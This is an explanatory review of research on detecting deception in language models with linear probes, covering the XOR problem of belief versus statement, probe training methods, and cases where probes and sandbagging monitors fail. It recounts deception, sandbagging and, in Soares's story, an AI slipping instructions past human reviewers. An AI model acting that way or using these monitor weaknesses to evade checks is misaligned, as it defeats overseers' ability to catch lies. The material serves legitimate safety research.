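The model computes its next-token probabilities p from h, the residual stream vector at the last position after the final layer, using a fixed function p = f(h). If two runs give different probabilities, their h vectors must therefore differ. Chat prompts usually end with the same formatting tokens, so the vector at the last position starts out identical in both runs. Since an MLP reads only its own position, the difference can then enter that position only through an attention head.

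The activations that differ between honest and deceptive answers may not be in the head that researchers are watching. That head might retrieve "Canberra" and write the same vector into the residual stream whether or not the model goes on to report the capital honestly. A difference somewhere in the network is therefore a reason to look at activations there, but it doesn't make every component useful to a detector. And when the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, there may be no difference to find beforehand. If it gives "Yes" and "No" equal chances, the same state can lead to either, and no detector could tell which is coming until the model has picked.

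Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a stronger result. For transformers built from smooth functions, with randomly chosen starting weights and ordinary training, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same final vector at the last token. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same vector. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from the activations at a single layer. The proof has exceptions, including quantisation, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory.

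So two contexts leave different traces even when the model answers "Yes" in both, honestly in one and as a lie in the other. A perfect detector therefore exists in principle, because the final state determines the prompt, and the prompt and the weights together determine what the model represents as true and, once the answer is part of the text, what it has said. But the detector might have to be as complicated as the model itself. The theorem also guarantees a difference between two prompts that differ only by a comma. It doesn't guarantee the kind of difference a useful detector needs, which is one that many lies share and honest answers lack.

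Experiments can test whether such a difference exists, and some results are encouraging. In Merrill and Srivastava's experiments, the effect of patching the same heads depended on whether the new activations came from an honest sentence. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two transcripts that are identical except for the persona in the system prompt, which is deceptive in one and honest in the other, and scores every token along a fixed direction. Since the words are otherwise the same, any difference in their scores must come from the context. That difference could reflect the persona description rather than an act of deception, but it shows that the network's state carries information that the words and the location don't.

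Brain-imaging researchers have found the same thing. *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies* (2021) compared people's brain activity when they could lie for their own benefit and when they could lie for someone else's. No single point in the brain differed reliably between the two, but a classifier that used the pattern of activity within the medial prefrontal cortex separated them with 98.61% accuracy.

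Lee and colleagues also tried to repair their lie detector. Removing the brain regions most affected by selfishness did little good, because the remaining classifier lost its ability to detect lies about as fast as it lost the unwanted signal. They had more success when they kept the regions and changed how the classifier weighted them. If w is the classifier's list of weights and q is the pattern of activity that goes with selfish choices in the control task, the corrected weights are

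w′ = w − (w·q / q·q) q

This correction is the same operation that removes a direction from a model's activations. Afterwards, the classifier's scores were almost uncorrelated with selfish choices, while its AUROC for single lies fell only from 0.566 to 0.560. It could also now tell lies from merely selfish messages with an AUROC of 0.533, which is better than chance but far too weak for practical use. A signal specific to deception survived in some regions, such as the superior frontal gyrus, but nothing useful was left in others, including part of the visual cortex. For language models, this suggests that excluding shared components may discard the signal along with the confound, and that subtracting an unwanted direction may work better.

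### A lie is a mismatch

The argument from selectivity would no longer hold if researchers found a component with a sufficiently clean signal. A second difficulty would remain even if they could read the relevant quantities perfectly. A lie is a mismatch between *b*, what the model represents as true, and *s*, what it states, and neither has an unusual value when the model lies.

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For yes-or-no questions, there are four combinations:

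| Question | Answer | b | s | Lie? | b + s − 2bs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | No | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | Yes | 0 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | No | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | Yes | 1 | 1 | No | 0 |

In this table, *b* is 1 in one of the two lies and one of the two honest answers, and the same is true of *s*. If all four combinations are equally common, a component that carries only *b* or only *s* gives no information about whether the model is lying.

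Adding the two signals together doesn't solve the problem, whatever weights they receive. Suppose that some linear score, x·b + y·s + k, is above zero for both lies and at or below zero for both honest answers. From the two lies,

y + k > 0 and x + k > 0, so x + y + 2k > 0.

From the two honest answers,

k ≤ 0 and x + y + k ≤ 0, so x + y + 2k ≤ 0.

These conclusions contradict each other, so no such score exists. Moving the threshold away from zero doesn't help, because it only changes k. A linear score can classify at most three of the four cases correctly, for example by flagging every case except the first.

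The formula b + s − 2bs works because it equals 1 for both lies and 0 for both honest answers. The product bs lets the meaning of one signal depend on the value of the other. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", or XOR, because it is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

Researchers can easily miss this limitation if they ask only about false claims, such as Sydney being the capital. Then *b* is always 0, and *s* alone identifies every lie. The resulting detector detects the answer "Yes" rather than lying, so it will also flag a lie when the model truthfully confirms that Canberra is the capital.

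### Why a linear probe can still succeed

The proof is about scores that are linear in *b* and *s*. A linear probe computes a score that is linear in the model's *activations*, which is a different matter, because the activations may already include the mismatch. The network is not linear, and a single MLP block could compute it with two simple neurons, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

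mismatch = max(0, b − s) + max(0, s − b)

If *b* and *s* are both 0 or both 1, both neurons output 0. If they differ, one of the neurons outputs 1. The block can write the result into the residual stream along a new direction, where a linear probe can read it. The proof therefore rules out linear probes only in places where the activations contain *b* and *s* separately and nothing that combines them. Where a probe reads also matters because *b* may be available while the model is still processing the question, but *s* isn't settled until the model has chosen its answer.

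A network that can compute the mismatch between belief and statement won't necessarily do so, and a model that lies on instruction doesn't need to. Let *i* be 1 if the prompt tells the model to lie and 0 otherwise. An obedient model's statement *s* matches its belief *b* when *i* is 0 and reverses it when *i* is 1, so s = b + i − 2bi. The mismatch then always equals *i*, so a linear probe could identify every one of these lies by detecting the instruction to lie, even if no part of the network compared belief with statement. Such a probe would be useful on uninstructed lies only if the model represented its own decision to lie in a similar way to the instruction.

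There is some evidence that models represent combinations of this kind without an obvious need for them. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, an online post, reports that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read the XOR of two unrelated properties of a sentence. One commenter suggested that the XOR is a side effect of the model computing each property slightly differently depending on whether the other is present. Attention heads that serve both properties would cause this, because a head that is fetching information about one has less capacity to fetch information about the other.

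If that is right, sharing components could actually *help* a detector. To see how, suppose that the model writes *b* along a direction u and *s* along a direction v, and that whenever both are 1 the interference adds a small shift of size ε along a third direction e:

h = b·u + s·v + ε·bs·e

If the three directions are at right angles to each other and have length 1, a linear probe with weights w = u + v − (2/ε)e gives w·h = b + s − 2bs, which is exactly the mismatch. The shift has to point in a new direction, because weakening the signals along u and v would not be enough. The smaller the shift, the more the probe amplifies noise along e. With ε = 0.05, it multiplies that noise by 40.

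The evidence for this is mixed. Another commenter tried a similar experiment on a different model and got over 90% accuracy on each property separately, but at most 75% on their XOR. We would expect 75% if the model didn't represent the combination at all, since a linear score could still classify three of the four cases correctly. Researchers have to test directly whether models reliably represent the particular combination of *b* and *s*.

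Even a perfect mismatch detector would not be a perfect deception detector. It would flag role-play and miss a salesperson who misleads with carefully chosen truths. Deception depends on the effect the model is trying to have on someone, and it is less obvious what to look for in the network to detect that.

### Descriptions of aims and descriptions of mechanisms

Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, argue that this problem is more basic than a lack of good tools. They distinguish two ways of describing a system. An *intentional* description gives it beliefs and desires, as in "the model wants to hide a mistake." An *algorithmic* description explains, step by step, how it produces its output. Angelou and Smith don't claim to know whether language models really have beliefs, but they think it is often useful to describe them as if they do.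 They also think that calling a model's behavior strategic deception is an intentional description, since strategic deception involves acting on beliefs about what others think.

Interpretability research produces algorithmic descriptions. To get from there to a deception detector, researchers need to know how the two kinds of description are related. The easiest possibility is what Angelou and Smith call a "simple correspondence", in which one variable in the algorithm matches one intentional state. They give refusal as an example. Some models have a direction in their activations that reliably triggers a refusal to answer, so a researcher can replace "the model has decided to refuse" with a measurement along that direction. A detector that watches one component for deception assumes that deception works in the same way. It might, but Angelou and Smith describe three other possibilities:

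- **Decomposition.** Deception may consist of simpler intentional states, which break down further until they reach states that do have simple correspondences. The relation between deception and the mechanism would then be real but complicated.
- **Redundancy.** The model may implement the same state in several ways. For example, it might have three slightly different representations of a fact and use one or another depending on how someone phrases the question. A detector that watched only one would miss the others.
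- **Irreducibility.** The state may arise from the behaviour of the whole system, with no shorter description at the level of its parts. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. Stable shapes called gliders travel across the grid, although the rules for individual cells contain nothing about gliders.

If the last possibility is right, looking for the deception component might be a category mistake. Angelou and Smith borrow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. The university is the way those parts are organised, not another building.

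In their work on multilevel interpretability, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) follow the neuroscientist David Marr in distinguishing what a system does, the steps by which it does it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register, for example, adds numbers, and it could do so in decimal or binary, using gears or silicon. The example also shows the problem with shared components, since the same gears turn for an honest bill and a padded one. He, Achterberg and colleagues observe that most research on deception in language models has studied the parts, with much less on what would count as lying for a model or which features of its situation determine whether it lies.

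Angelou and Smith think researchers probably can't build a reliable detector just by understanding more algorithms, without resolving this uncertainty. This seems right for a detector that depends on explaining the mechanism, but a probe trained on labelled examples might work without anyone understanding why. Even an irreducible state is implemented by something in the network, and a classifier needs only a reliable trace of it. But someone still has to label the examples, and deciding which are deceptive requires an intentional description. For Angelou and Smith, whether an example is deceptive depends on whether the model would behave differently if the situation, or its beliefs about other people, were different.

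### Harmless steps that add up to deception

Soares (2023), in *Deep Deceptiveness*, gives a more pessimistic argument, which is roughly as follows. If misleading its overseers would help an AI system achieve its goals, that is a fact about the world, not a part of the system. A capable system has general methods for noticing and exploiting useful facts, each of them harmless and necessary for ordinary work. Together, these methods may produce deception even if the system contains nothing that resembles a deception component.

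Soares illustrates this with a made-up story about an AI that designs experiments for a laboratory run by humans. Its developers have trained it against deception, which has left it with internal mechanisms that shut down any thought resembling deception. The story then proceeds in small steps:

1. The AI notices that long lists of instructions cause delays. The cause is that people are reviewing the lists, but the AI can't think about this, because thinking about human review is too close to thinking about how to avoid it.
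2. It extrapolates from the delays and concludes that its latest list, the longest so far, might lock up the laboratory for 200 years. It looks for a way to avoid this.
3. Its search keeps stalling, because some of the relevant thoughts trigger the mechanisms against deception. A separate process, whose job is to fix stalled reasoning, takes over.
4. That process tries a standard technique. It translates the problem into an abstract network of points and connections, and searches for a path to the goal.
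5. The search finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so smaller requests first.

The AI has found a way to get its instructions past the reviewers without having a thought that the mechanisms detect as deceptive. Those mechanisms have never had to work on abstract networks, and extending them to do so might also damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or plan routes through a computer network, because it uses the same search for those tasks as for getting past the reviewers. This is an extreme case of the difficulty with shared components, because only general problem-solving is left to watch.

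Soares sees two possible solutions. Developers could build a system with goals that deception would not serve, so that it could consider deceiving them and correctly conclude that it shouldn't. Or they could ensure that the system never combines its methods in this way, which Soares thinks would require a very deep understanding of how it reasons.

The story is an illustration, not evidence, and Soares calls it fanciful and unlikely. Mark Xu, an alignment researcher who commented on a draft, asked why the AI would next try something as elaborate as translating the problem into a network when more mundane strategies should be available. Soares agreed that this was a fair question. The story also depends on developers training the system against signs of deception, which makes its normal reasoning stall and leads it to look for another route. A detector whose output never influences training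 would not create the same pressure, although a sufficiently flexible system might still reach the same plan by a route the detector doesn't cover.

Simulated organisms have misled an overseer without any apparent thought of misleading. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, a follow-up to Soares's essay, recounts a 2000 experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria studied simulated organisms that copy themselves and evolve. Ofria wanted to limit how fast they multiplied, so the program tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment, stop copying themselves while in it, and start again once released. The follow-up describes the deception as a property of the environment and its overseer more than of the organisms. Ofria finally solved the problem by watching for the unwanted outcome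 itself and shutting it down as it began.

This shows that selection can produce behaviour that defeats a test without producing anything that represents the tester. The organisms had no beliefs about Ofria, so they weren't *strategically* deceptive. They were closer to the model that answers wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. A system that misleads people flexibly, in new situations, probably has to keep track of something about them.

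### What a capable liar has to keep track of

The main reply to arguments of this kind is that lying well may require a model to represent both the truth and what the listener believes. Angelou and Smith themselves say that strategic deception depends on the model's beliefs about what others think and how they will react to its actions. They suggest studying such prerequisites separately, along with the model's knowledge of itself and its ability to pursue long-term goals and hide its reasoning. These abilities appear often in ordinary use, so researchers can train classifiers to detect them without waiting for a model to scheme.

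Tracking the listener's belief would also help with the cases that a simple mismatch between *b* and *s* gets wrong. Let *ℓ* stand for whether the model expects the listener to believe a claim after reading its answer. Suppose that a model selling a used car represents the claim "this car has no serious defects" as false:

| Case | b: represents the claim as true | s: states the claim | ℓ: expects the listener to believe it |
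|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the defects | No | No | No |
| Lies about the defects | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions only a recent service | No | No | Yes |
| Plays a dishonest seller in a drama exercise | No | Yes | No |

Comparing *b* with *s* picks out the second and fourth cases, while comparing *b* with *ℓ* picks out the second and third, which are the deceptive ones. The model's goal still matters, because the model might expect a misunderstanding that it doesn't want and can't prevent. But these quantities are more promising to look for than a single component for deception.

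None of these prerequisites is a deception signal on its own. A teacher correcting a mistake also keeps track of both the truth and the student's false belief. A component that represents the listener's beliefs would be active in both teaching and deceiving, so an alarm based on its activity would again lack selectivity. The comparison between *b* and *ℓ* is another XOR, so a linear probe could read it only if the network had already combined the two. Angelou and Smith also accept that some of the prerequisites might themselves be irreducible.

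Even in Soares's story, a detector still has something to read, because the AI keeps track of its overseers. When the AI translates its problem into an abstract network, some of the points stand for the human operators, and the strengths of their connections represent how carefully each operator checks the AI's work. A probe trained on ordinary conversations would probably miss this, because the format has nothing to do with people or honesty.

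## What does a probe learn from honest and deceptive examples?

Fitting a linear probe finds whatever direction separates the honest examples from the deceptive ones, without using a definition of deception. To interpret the probe, we therefore need to know how the researchers made the two groups and what else differed between them.

### How researchers build a deception probe

Many recent studies copy or test a method from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The paper came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and used the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

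Researchers start with a list of true facts and run the model on each one under two system prompts (the instructions that come before the user's message). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives one prompt as "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." The other has "deceptive" in place of "honest". In both runs the researchers write the model's reply themselves, using the same true sentence, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. They assign the label 1 to the run with the deceptive prompt and 0 to the run with the honest one. Because every reply is true, this training set contains no actual lies, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out.

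Next they choose which tokens to read. They skip the prompt, where a probe could separate the groups by detecting the word "deceptive", and the last five tokens of the reply. After "The blue whale is the", the model could still continue with "largest" or "smallest", and they hope its activations at that point reflect what it intends to do. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* repeats the method on a smaller model and uses only 7 of the 56 tokens in one example. Even when the prompt is skipped, attention heads carry information from it into the activations on the reply.

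Researchers usually pick the layer at which a probe best separates held-out training examples. These pairs are so easy to separate that in the smaller model, AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, which gives little reason to prefer one of those layers over another. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe on the 70-billion-parameter model and found that the earliest layer with the best score was layer 4 of 80. It would be surprising if activations that early represented a decision to deceive, but they could easily represent the instruction. They instead used layer 22, which did best on a separate set of role-play scenarios and matches the original choice.

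The fitting itself is logistic regression. Let x be the activation at one token, with each entry rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the training set. The probe converts a score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + k))

and the procedure chooses w and k to minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where y is the label. The sum grows when the probe is confidently wrong, and the last term penalises large weights. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set λ to 10. Some penalty is necessary because an activation has thousands of entries and the training set may have only a few hundred facts, so many different directions can separate the groups perfectly. The penalty favours a direction that needs only small weights, which may or may not be the one that tracks deception.

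The researchers score a whole reply by averaging the scores of its tokens. They then run the model on ordinary chat unrelated to deception and set the threshold so that 1% of those replies exceed it. Averaging can hide a short lie. If honest tokens score −1 and lying tokens score 3, a 100-token reply containing a ten-token lie averages −0.6, much closer to a fully honest reply than to a fully deceptive one.

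### How well it works

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on situations quite unlike its training data. In one, the model plays a stock trader that has acted on an insider tip and hides this from its manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, which is called sandbagging. They also used 371 role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. The probe separated honest from deceptive replies with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

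This is a strong result for a probe trained without examples of lying. The researchers also tried difference-of-means probes, sparse autoencoder features, and a probe trained on simple stories in which a character has an incentive either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. Logistic regression was the best at separating deceptive replies from unrelated chat, but the methods differed less at separating deceptive replies from honest ones.

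They also report that the probe sometimes fires on completely honest replies and that averaging over tokens causes errors. Its score depends partly on whether the scenario relates to deception, not only on whether the reply is deceptive. They consider such probes promising but not yet a robust defence.

The 1% false-positive rate comes from ordinary chat, which rarely involves insider tips or secrets. A company using the probe would care most about situations where deception is more likely. Because the probe's output depends on the scenario, it might flag honest replies in those situations far more than 1% of the time.

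### What might the probe be reading?

The two runs in a training pair differ in several ways, and a probe could use any of them. The table lists some of these differences, each with a case that would distinguish it from deception.

| Property | Does it differ within a training pair? | A case that would separate it from deception |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is false | No, both replies contain the same true fact | An honest mistake |
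| The model intends to deceive | Possibly | None, if this is what deception means |
| The prompt asks for deception | Yes | A model that disobeys and tells the truth |
| The model is playing a deceptive character | Yes | A novelist's dialogue for a liar |
| The text is about deception | Yes, to some extent | An honest answer to a question about fraud |

Falsehood is the only property the probe can't have learned from these pairs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues designed them this way to capture an intention to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues argue that such probes do detect this intention. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the prompts, facts, tokens and layer. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts 2.5%. A second model gave nearly the same figures.

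We would expect that result whether the probes detect intent or the instruction, because the prompt is the only difference between the two groups, and changing it changes the probe. The same researchers also found that the probe with the default prompts flagged a lot of harmless fiction. Sensitivity to invented or role-played text explains this more easily than an intention to deceive does.

The role-play scenarios offer better evidence for Goldowsky-Dill's interpretation. Each pair has the same scenario and question, and only the answer differs. A probe that responded only to the prompt would score both answers about the same, giving an AUROC near 0.5. Theirs reached 0.964, so at least on this model, the probe was detecting something about the answer. The probes in the smaller-model replication look more like prompt detectors. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on a test where the answers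 were identical and only the background scenario made one of them deceptive, but none scored above 0.706 on the role-play pairs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* suggests model size as the likely reason for the gap with the original.

von Klinski and colleagues then found a case in which the probe fails on the large model as well. They prompted it to play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who thinks the Sun orbits the Earth. When they compared a character's false answers with true answers from the ordinary assistant, their rebuilt version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.862. But here the prompt alone gives away the label. When they placed both answers after the same character's prompt, AUROC fell to 0.438.

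One defense of the probe is that a flat-earther who calls the Earth flat isn't trying to deceive anyone. von Klinski and colleagues count the answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant self, but not everyone would agree. The probe's result on another of their tests is harder to excuse. They gave the model a sum such as 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets, breaking the rule, and the wrong answer came in square ones. This test involves no deceptive character, yet the AUROC was 0.170, so the probe usually gave the *correct* answer the higher deception score.

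The probe seems to have learned, in part, to detect disobedience. The training pairs could have taught it this, since stating a true fact obeys the honest prompt and disobeys the deceptive one, though dropping the last five tokens should weaken the effect. Disobedience might also explain an example from Natarajan and colleagues. They told a model to act as a spokesperson who protects Boeing's reputation, then asked whether the company had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The default probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

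On a set of questions where models are under pressure to lie despite knowing the facts, the default probe's AUROC was 0.374. A score this far below chance can have a mundane explanation that doesn't require the model to have learned, for example, to disguise what it knows. This explanation is easiest to see in a case simple enough to work out exactly.

### A secret bit

In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a model plays a game in which the system prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with a single letter, using a code that changes on every trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so that no letter always stands for the same answer.

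Suppose we want to know whether the model still represents the truth when it lies to a rival. An obvious approach is to fit a truth probe on ally trials, where the model answers honestly, and apply it to rival trials. Let *t* be the true bit and *a* the answer that the game prescribes:

| User | t | a |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the truth *t* and the prescribed answer *a* are always equal, so labeling the trials with either one gives the fitting procedure the same activations and labels, and produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". Testing the probe on more ally trials can't reveal which property it tracks, because on each trial it will be right about both or wrong about both.

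The two interpretations come apart on rival trials, where they give exactly opposite verdicts. Take two random rival trials, one with t = 1 and one with t = 0, and call the probe's scores r₁ and r₀. If we treat it as a truth probe, its AUROC is

A_truth = P(r₁ > r₀) + ½ P(r₁ = r₀)

If we treat it as a probe for the prescribed answer, the groups swap places, because *a* is 1 exactly when *t* is 0:

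A_prescribed = P(r₀ > r₁) + ½ P(r₁ = r₀)

Either r₁ is larger, or r₀ is larger, or they are equal, so these probabilities add up to 1. Therefore

A_truth + A_prescribed = 1

This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model and any layer. A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 is also a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.994. Its failure as a truth probe doesn't show that the activations no longer encode the truth.

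To test whether the models still encoded the truth, Jayabahu fitted another probe on both ally and rival trials, labelled with the true bit. Some models had learned the game through reinforcement learning that rewarded honest answers to allies and false answers to rivals. Others followed an instruction to lie to rivals. The table gives AUROCs for the true bit on rival trials, measured at the final layer just before the model answers.

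| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on allies | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (mean of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Gemma lied to every rival, and the ally-fitted probe ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards. The probe fitted on both kinds of trial recovered the true bit every time from the same activations. Reversing the sign of the ally-fitted probe would correct its ranking of the rival trials but reverse its ranking of the ally trials, so the two probes differ by more than sign. Their directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to 0.59 in four of the rewarded models.

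Mistral is an exception, but it doesn't contradict the algebra, which shows that ally trials can't determine what a probe tracks, not that the probe will always follow the prescribed answer. Mistral's 53.5% lying rate is also misleading. The model gave every rival the same answer, which was false whenever the bit had the other value, rather than learning to lie about half the time. Jayabahu recommends reporting the lying rate separately for each true value of the bit, which would reveal this pattern.

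The probe's performance also depends on which layer it reads. In one Gemma run, the ally-fitted probe ranked the trials correctly in earlier layers, but fell below chance at layer 26 of 42 and reached an AUROC of 0.008 at layer 27. Campbell and colleagues saw a similar reversal in the later layers of Llama-2, but the word the model was about to say might have caused it. Jayabahu's changing code makes that explanation less likely for the Gemma run.

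#### Two probes that pass the same test

Researchers often compare conditions by fitting a new probe for each one, but Jayabahu shows that refitting can itself create a difference between conditions. In a variant of the game without the letter code, the same Llama-3.1-8B model received 15 versions of the instruction to lie to rivals, from a mild hint to a strict order. Jayabahu fitted a probe on the ally trials from one reference version and applied it to the other 14 without refitting it. Its AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while the AUROC of probes fitted separately for each version ranged from 0.080 to 1.000.

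For one version of the instruction, the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, though both had been 100% accurate on held-out ally trials. The frozen probe's high score suggests that the wording of this instruction did not scramble the model's representation of the truth, although someone with only the new probes might conclude that it did. The rate of lying doesn't explain the new probe's low score either, because another version produced nearly the same rate (80.3% against 80.5%) and its new probe scored 0.998.

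Freezing a probe isn't always better than training a new one. When Jayabahu applied a probe from the original game to a harder version in which the model has to work out the bit, the probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. Reporting results for both frozen and new probes would at least make it clear when a difference might come from the probe.

#### How far the result goes

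The most serious limitation is that the system prompt contains the bit, so a probe that recovers it might be reading a copy of the prompt that the network has carried forward. That would tell us little about whether a model keeps track of facts it had to infer.

Jayabahu's harder version addresses this in part. In an example prompt, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 and perfect from layer 24, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. We would expect this if the model computed the answer over successive layers. However, that model had only been instructed to lie, not trained to, and it lied to rivals 54.5% of the time. Reward training failed in all three attempts to make a model lie reliably about a bit it had to infer.

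The comparison between the probes is also uneven, because the one fitted on both kinds of trial used about 700 examples and the one fitted only on ally trials used about 350. Jayabahu didn't repeat the comparison with equal numbers, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels and how much from having more data. More importantly, fitting on both requires rival trials labeled with the truth, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying won't have. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused the failures other researchers have reported, only that a score below chance isn't enough to show that a model has lost or hidden the truth.

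### Learning who wrote the text

Detectors that never look inside the model can make the same mistake. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (ICLR 2026), Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested sandbagging detectors that work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a piece of text. The detectors caught 89% of the deceptive cases on a test set containing text from several models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model.

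The detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. They could also separate two sets of honest answers when different models had written them. If most of the deceptive examples in a dataset come from one model and most of the honest ones from another, the writing model's style predicts the label as well as deception does, and is probably easier to detect. A probe on activations could likewise learn to tell two models apart if researchers took its honest examples from an original model and its deceptive ones from a copy they had trained to lie.

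Lin and colleagues found a related problem with using a trusted model as a monitor. The monitor tended to rate wrong answers as more suspicious, whether or not they came from sandbagging. They recommend comparing text from the same model, controlling for whether answers are correct, and checking that a detector finds nothing when both sets are honest. A method that looked for inconsistency across contexts caught 67% of sandbagging cases with a 5% false-positive rate, so the text contained some evidence of sandbagging.

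### Varying context and truth independently

The remedy is to build training and test sets in which the context and the truth vary independently. For yes-or-no questions, a balanced set has eight kinds of example, covering every combination of an honest or deceptive instruction, a claim that the model represents as true or false, and an answer of "Yes" or "No". With equal numbers of each, the instruction, the truth of the claim and the answer each match the label "lie" half the time, so none of them alone predicts the label. The proof about mismatches implies that a linear probe can then succeed only if the activations already combine what the model represents as true with what it says.

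Some of these examples are hard to collect. Lies under an honest instruction and truthful answers under a deceptive one both require the model to disobey. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the labels "told to lie" and "lied" agree. If the model lies at a rate d_h under the honest instruction and d_d under the deceptive one, and each instruction applies to half of the trials, then

agreement = ½ [(1 − d_h) + d_d]

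The instruction label and the lie label agree when the model is told to be honest and doesn't lie, or is told to deceive and does. In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed on 78.5% of trials, leaving plenty of disagreements to learn from. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, so its labels agreed on every trial, and more data from the same setup would not distinguish them. To expect 25 disagreements, a researcher needs 100 trials if agreement is 75%, 500 if it is 95%, and 2,500 if it is 99%.

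Jayabahu also used cases where models disobeyed instructions to test whether a probe for the instruction can detect lies. Jayabahu fitted each probe on four wordings of the instruction and tested it on a fifth. Only two of the five tests had enough of both lies and truthful answers. At the final layer, the probe ranked lies slightly above truthful answers in one of these tests (AUROC 0.607) and far below them in the other (AUROC 0.080). A probe this inconsistent across wordings can't reliably detect lies, even if it recognises instructions well.

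Researchers can also fill the missing cells by writing the answers themselves. von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on simple true and false statements, then added yes-or-no questions under a system prompt that told the model to give the wrong answer. They inserted both the right and the wrong answer after each question and labelled them by whether they were correct, so the correct answer was the disobedient and unlikely one. When both answers followed the same character's prompt, this probe scored 0.976, compared with 0.438 for the copy of Goldowsky-Dill's probe. It scored 1.000 on the test with the brackets. But the model didn't choose to tell any of these lies, so the probe learned to recognise false statements in the model's reply and might not detect a misleading answer that is literally true.

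Removing one unwanted clue can leave others in place. von Klinski and colleagues also tested a probe by Cundy and Gleave, which had been trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt. Its AUROC was 0.901 when both answers followed the same character's prompt, but 0.032 on the bracket test. Another probe reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?" On Gemma 4, this probe was almost perfect on all three tests that von Klinski's team had designed to expose unwanted clues. It still scored only 0.171 on the characters who deny basic facts, which suggests that it was relying on a clue that those tests didn't vary.

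## Does a detector trained on one kind of lie catch another?

Testing a probe on a different kind of lie is a good way to find out whether it relies on a clue found only in its training data. If it detects deception itself, it should keep working when the topic, the role and the motive for lying all change.

Changing the topic is a weak test of a lie detector if the request to lie stays the same. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on a small Qwen model's honest and lying answers to questions from one subject (geography, science or history). Whichever subject it was trained on, the probe perfectly ranked lies above honest answers in the other two. But all the prompts followed one template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

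### Lies with and without an instruction

Researchers can easily produce many lies by instructing a model to lie, but most lies worth catching are spontaneous. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, trained probes on both kinds in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the spontaneous cases, the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so, and another model judged whether it had deceived.

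Probes trained on spontaneous deception distinguished instructed deception from honest outputs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed deception reached an AUROC of at best 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves fainter traces, so a probe that can find them also easily detects the more obvious traces of instructed deception.

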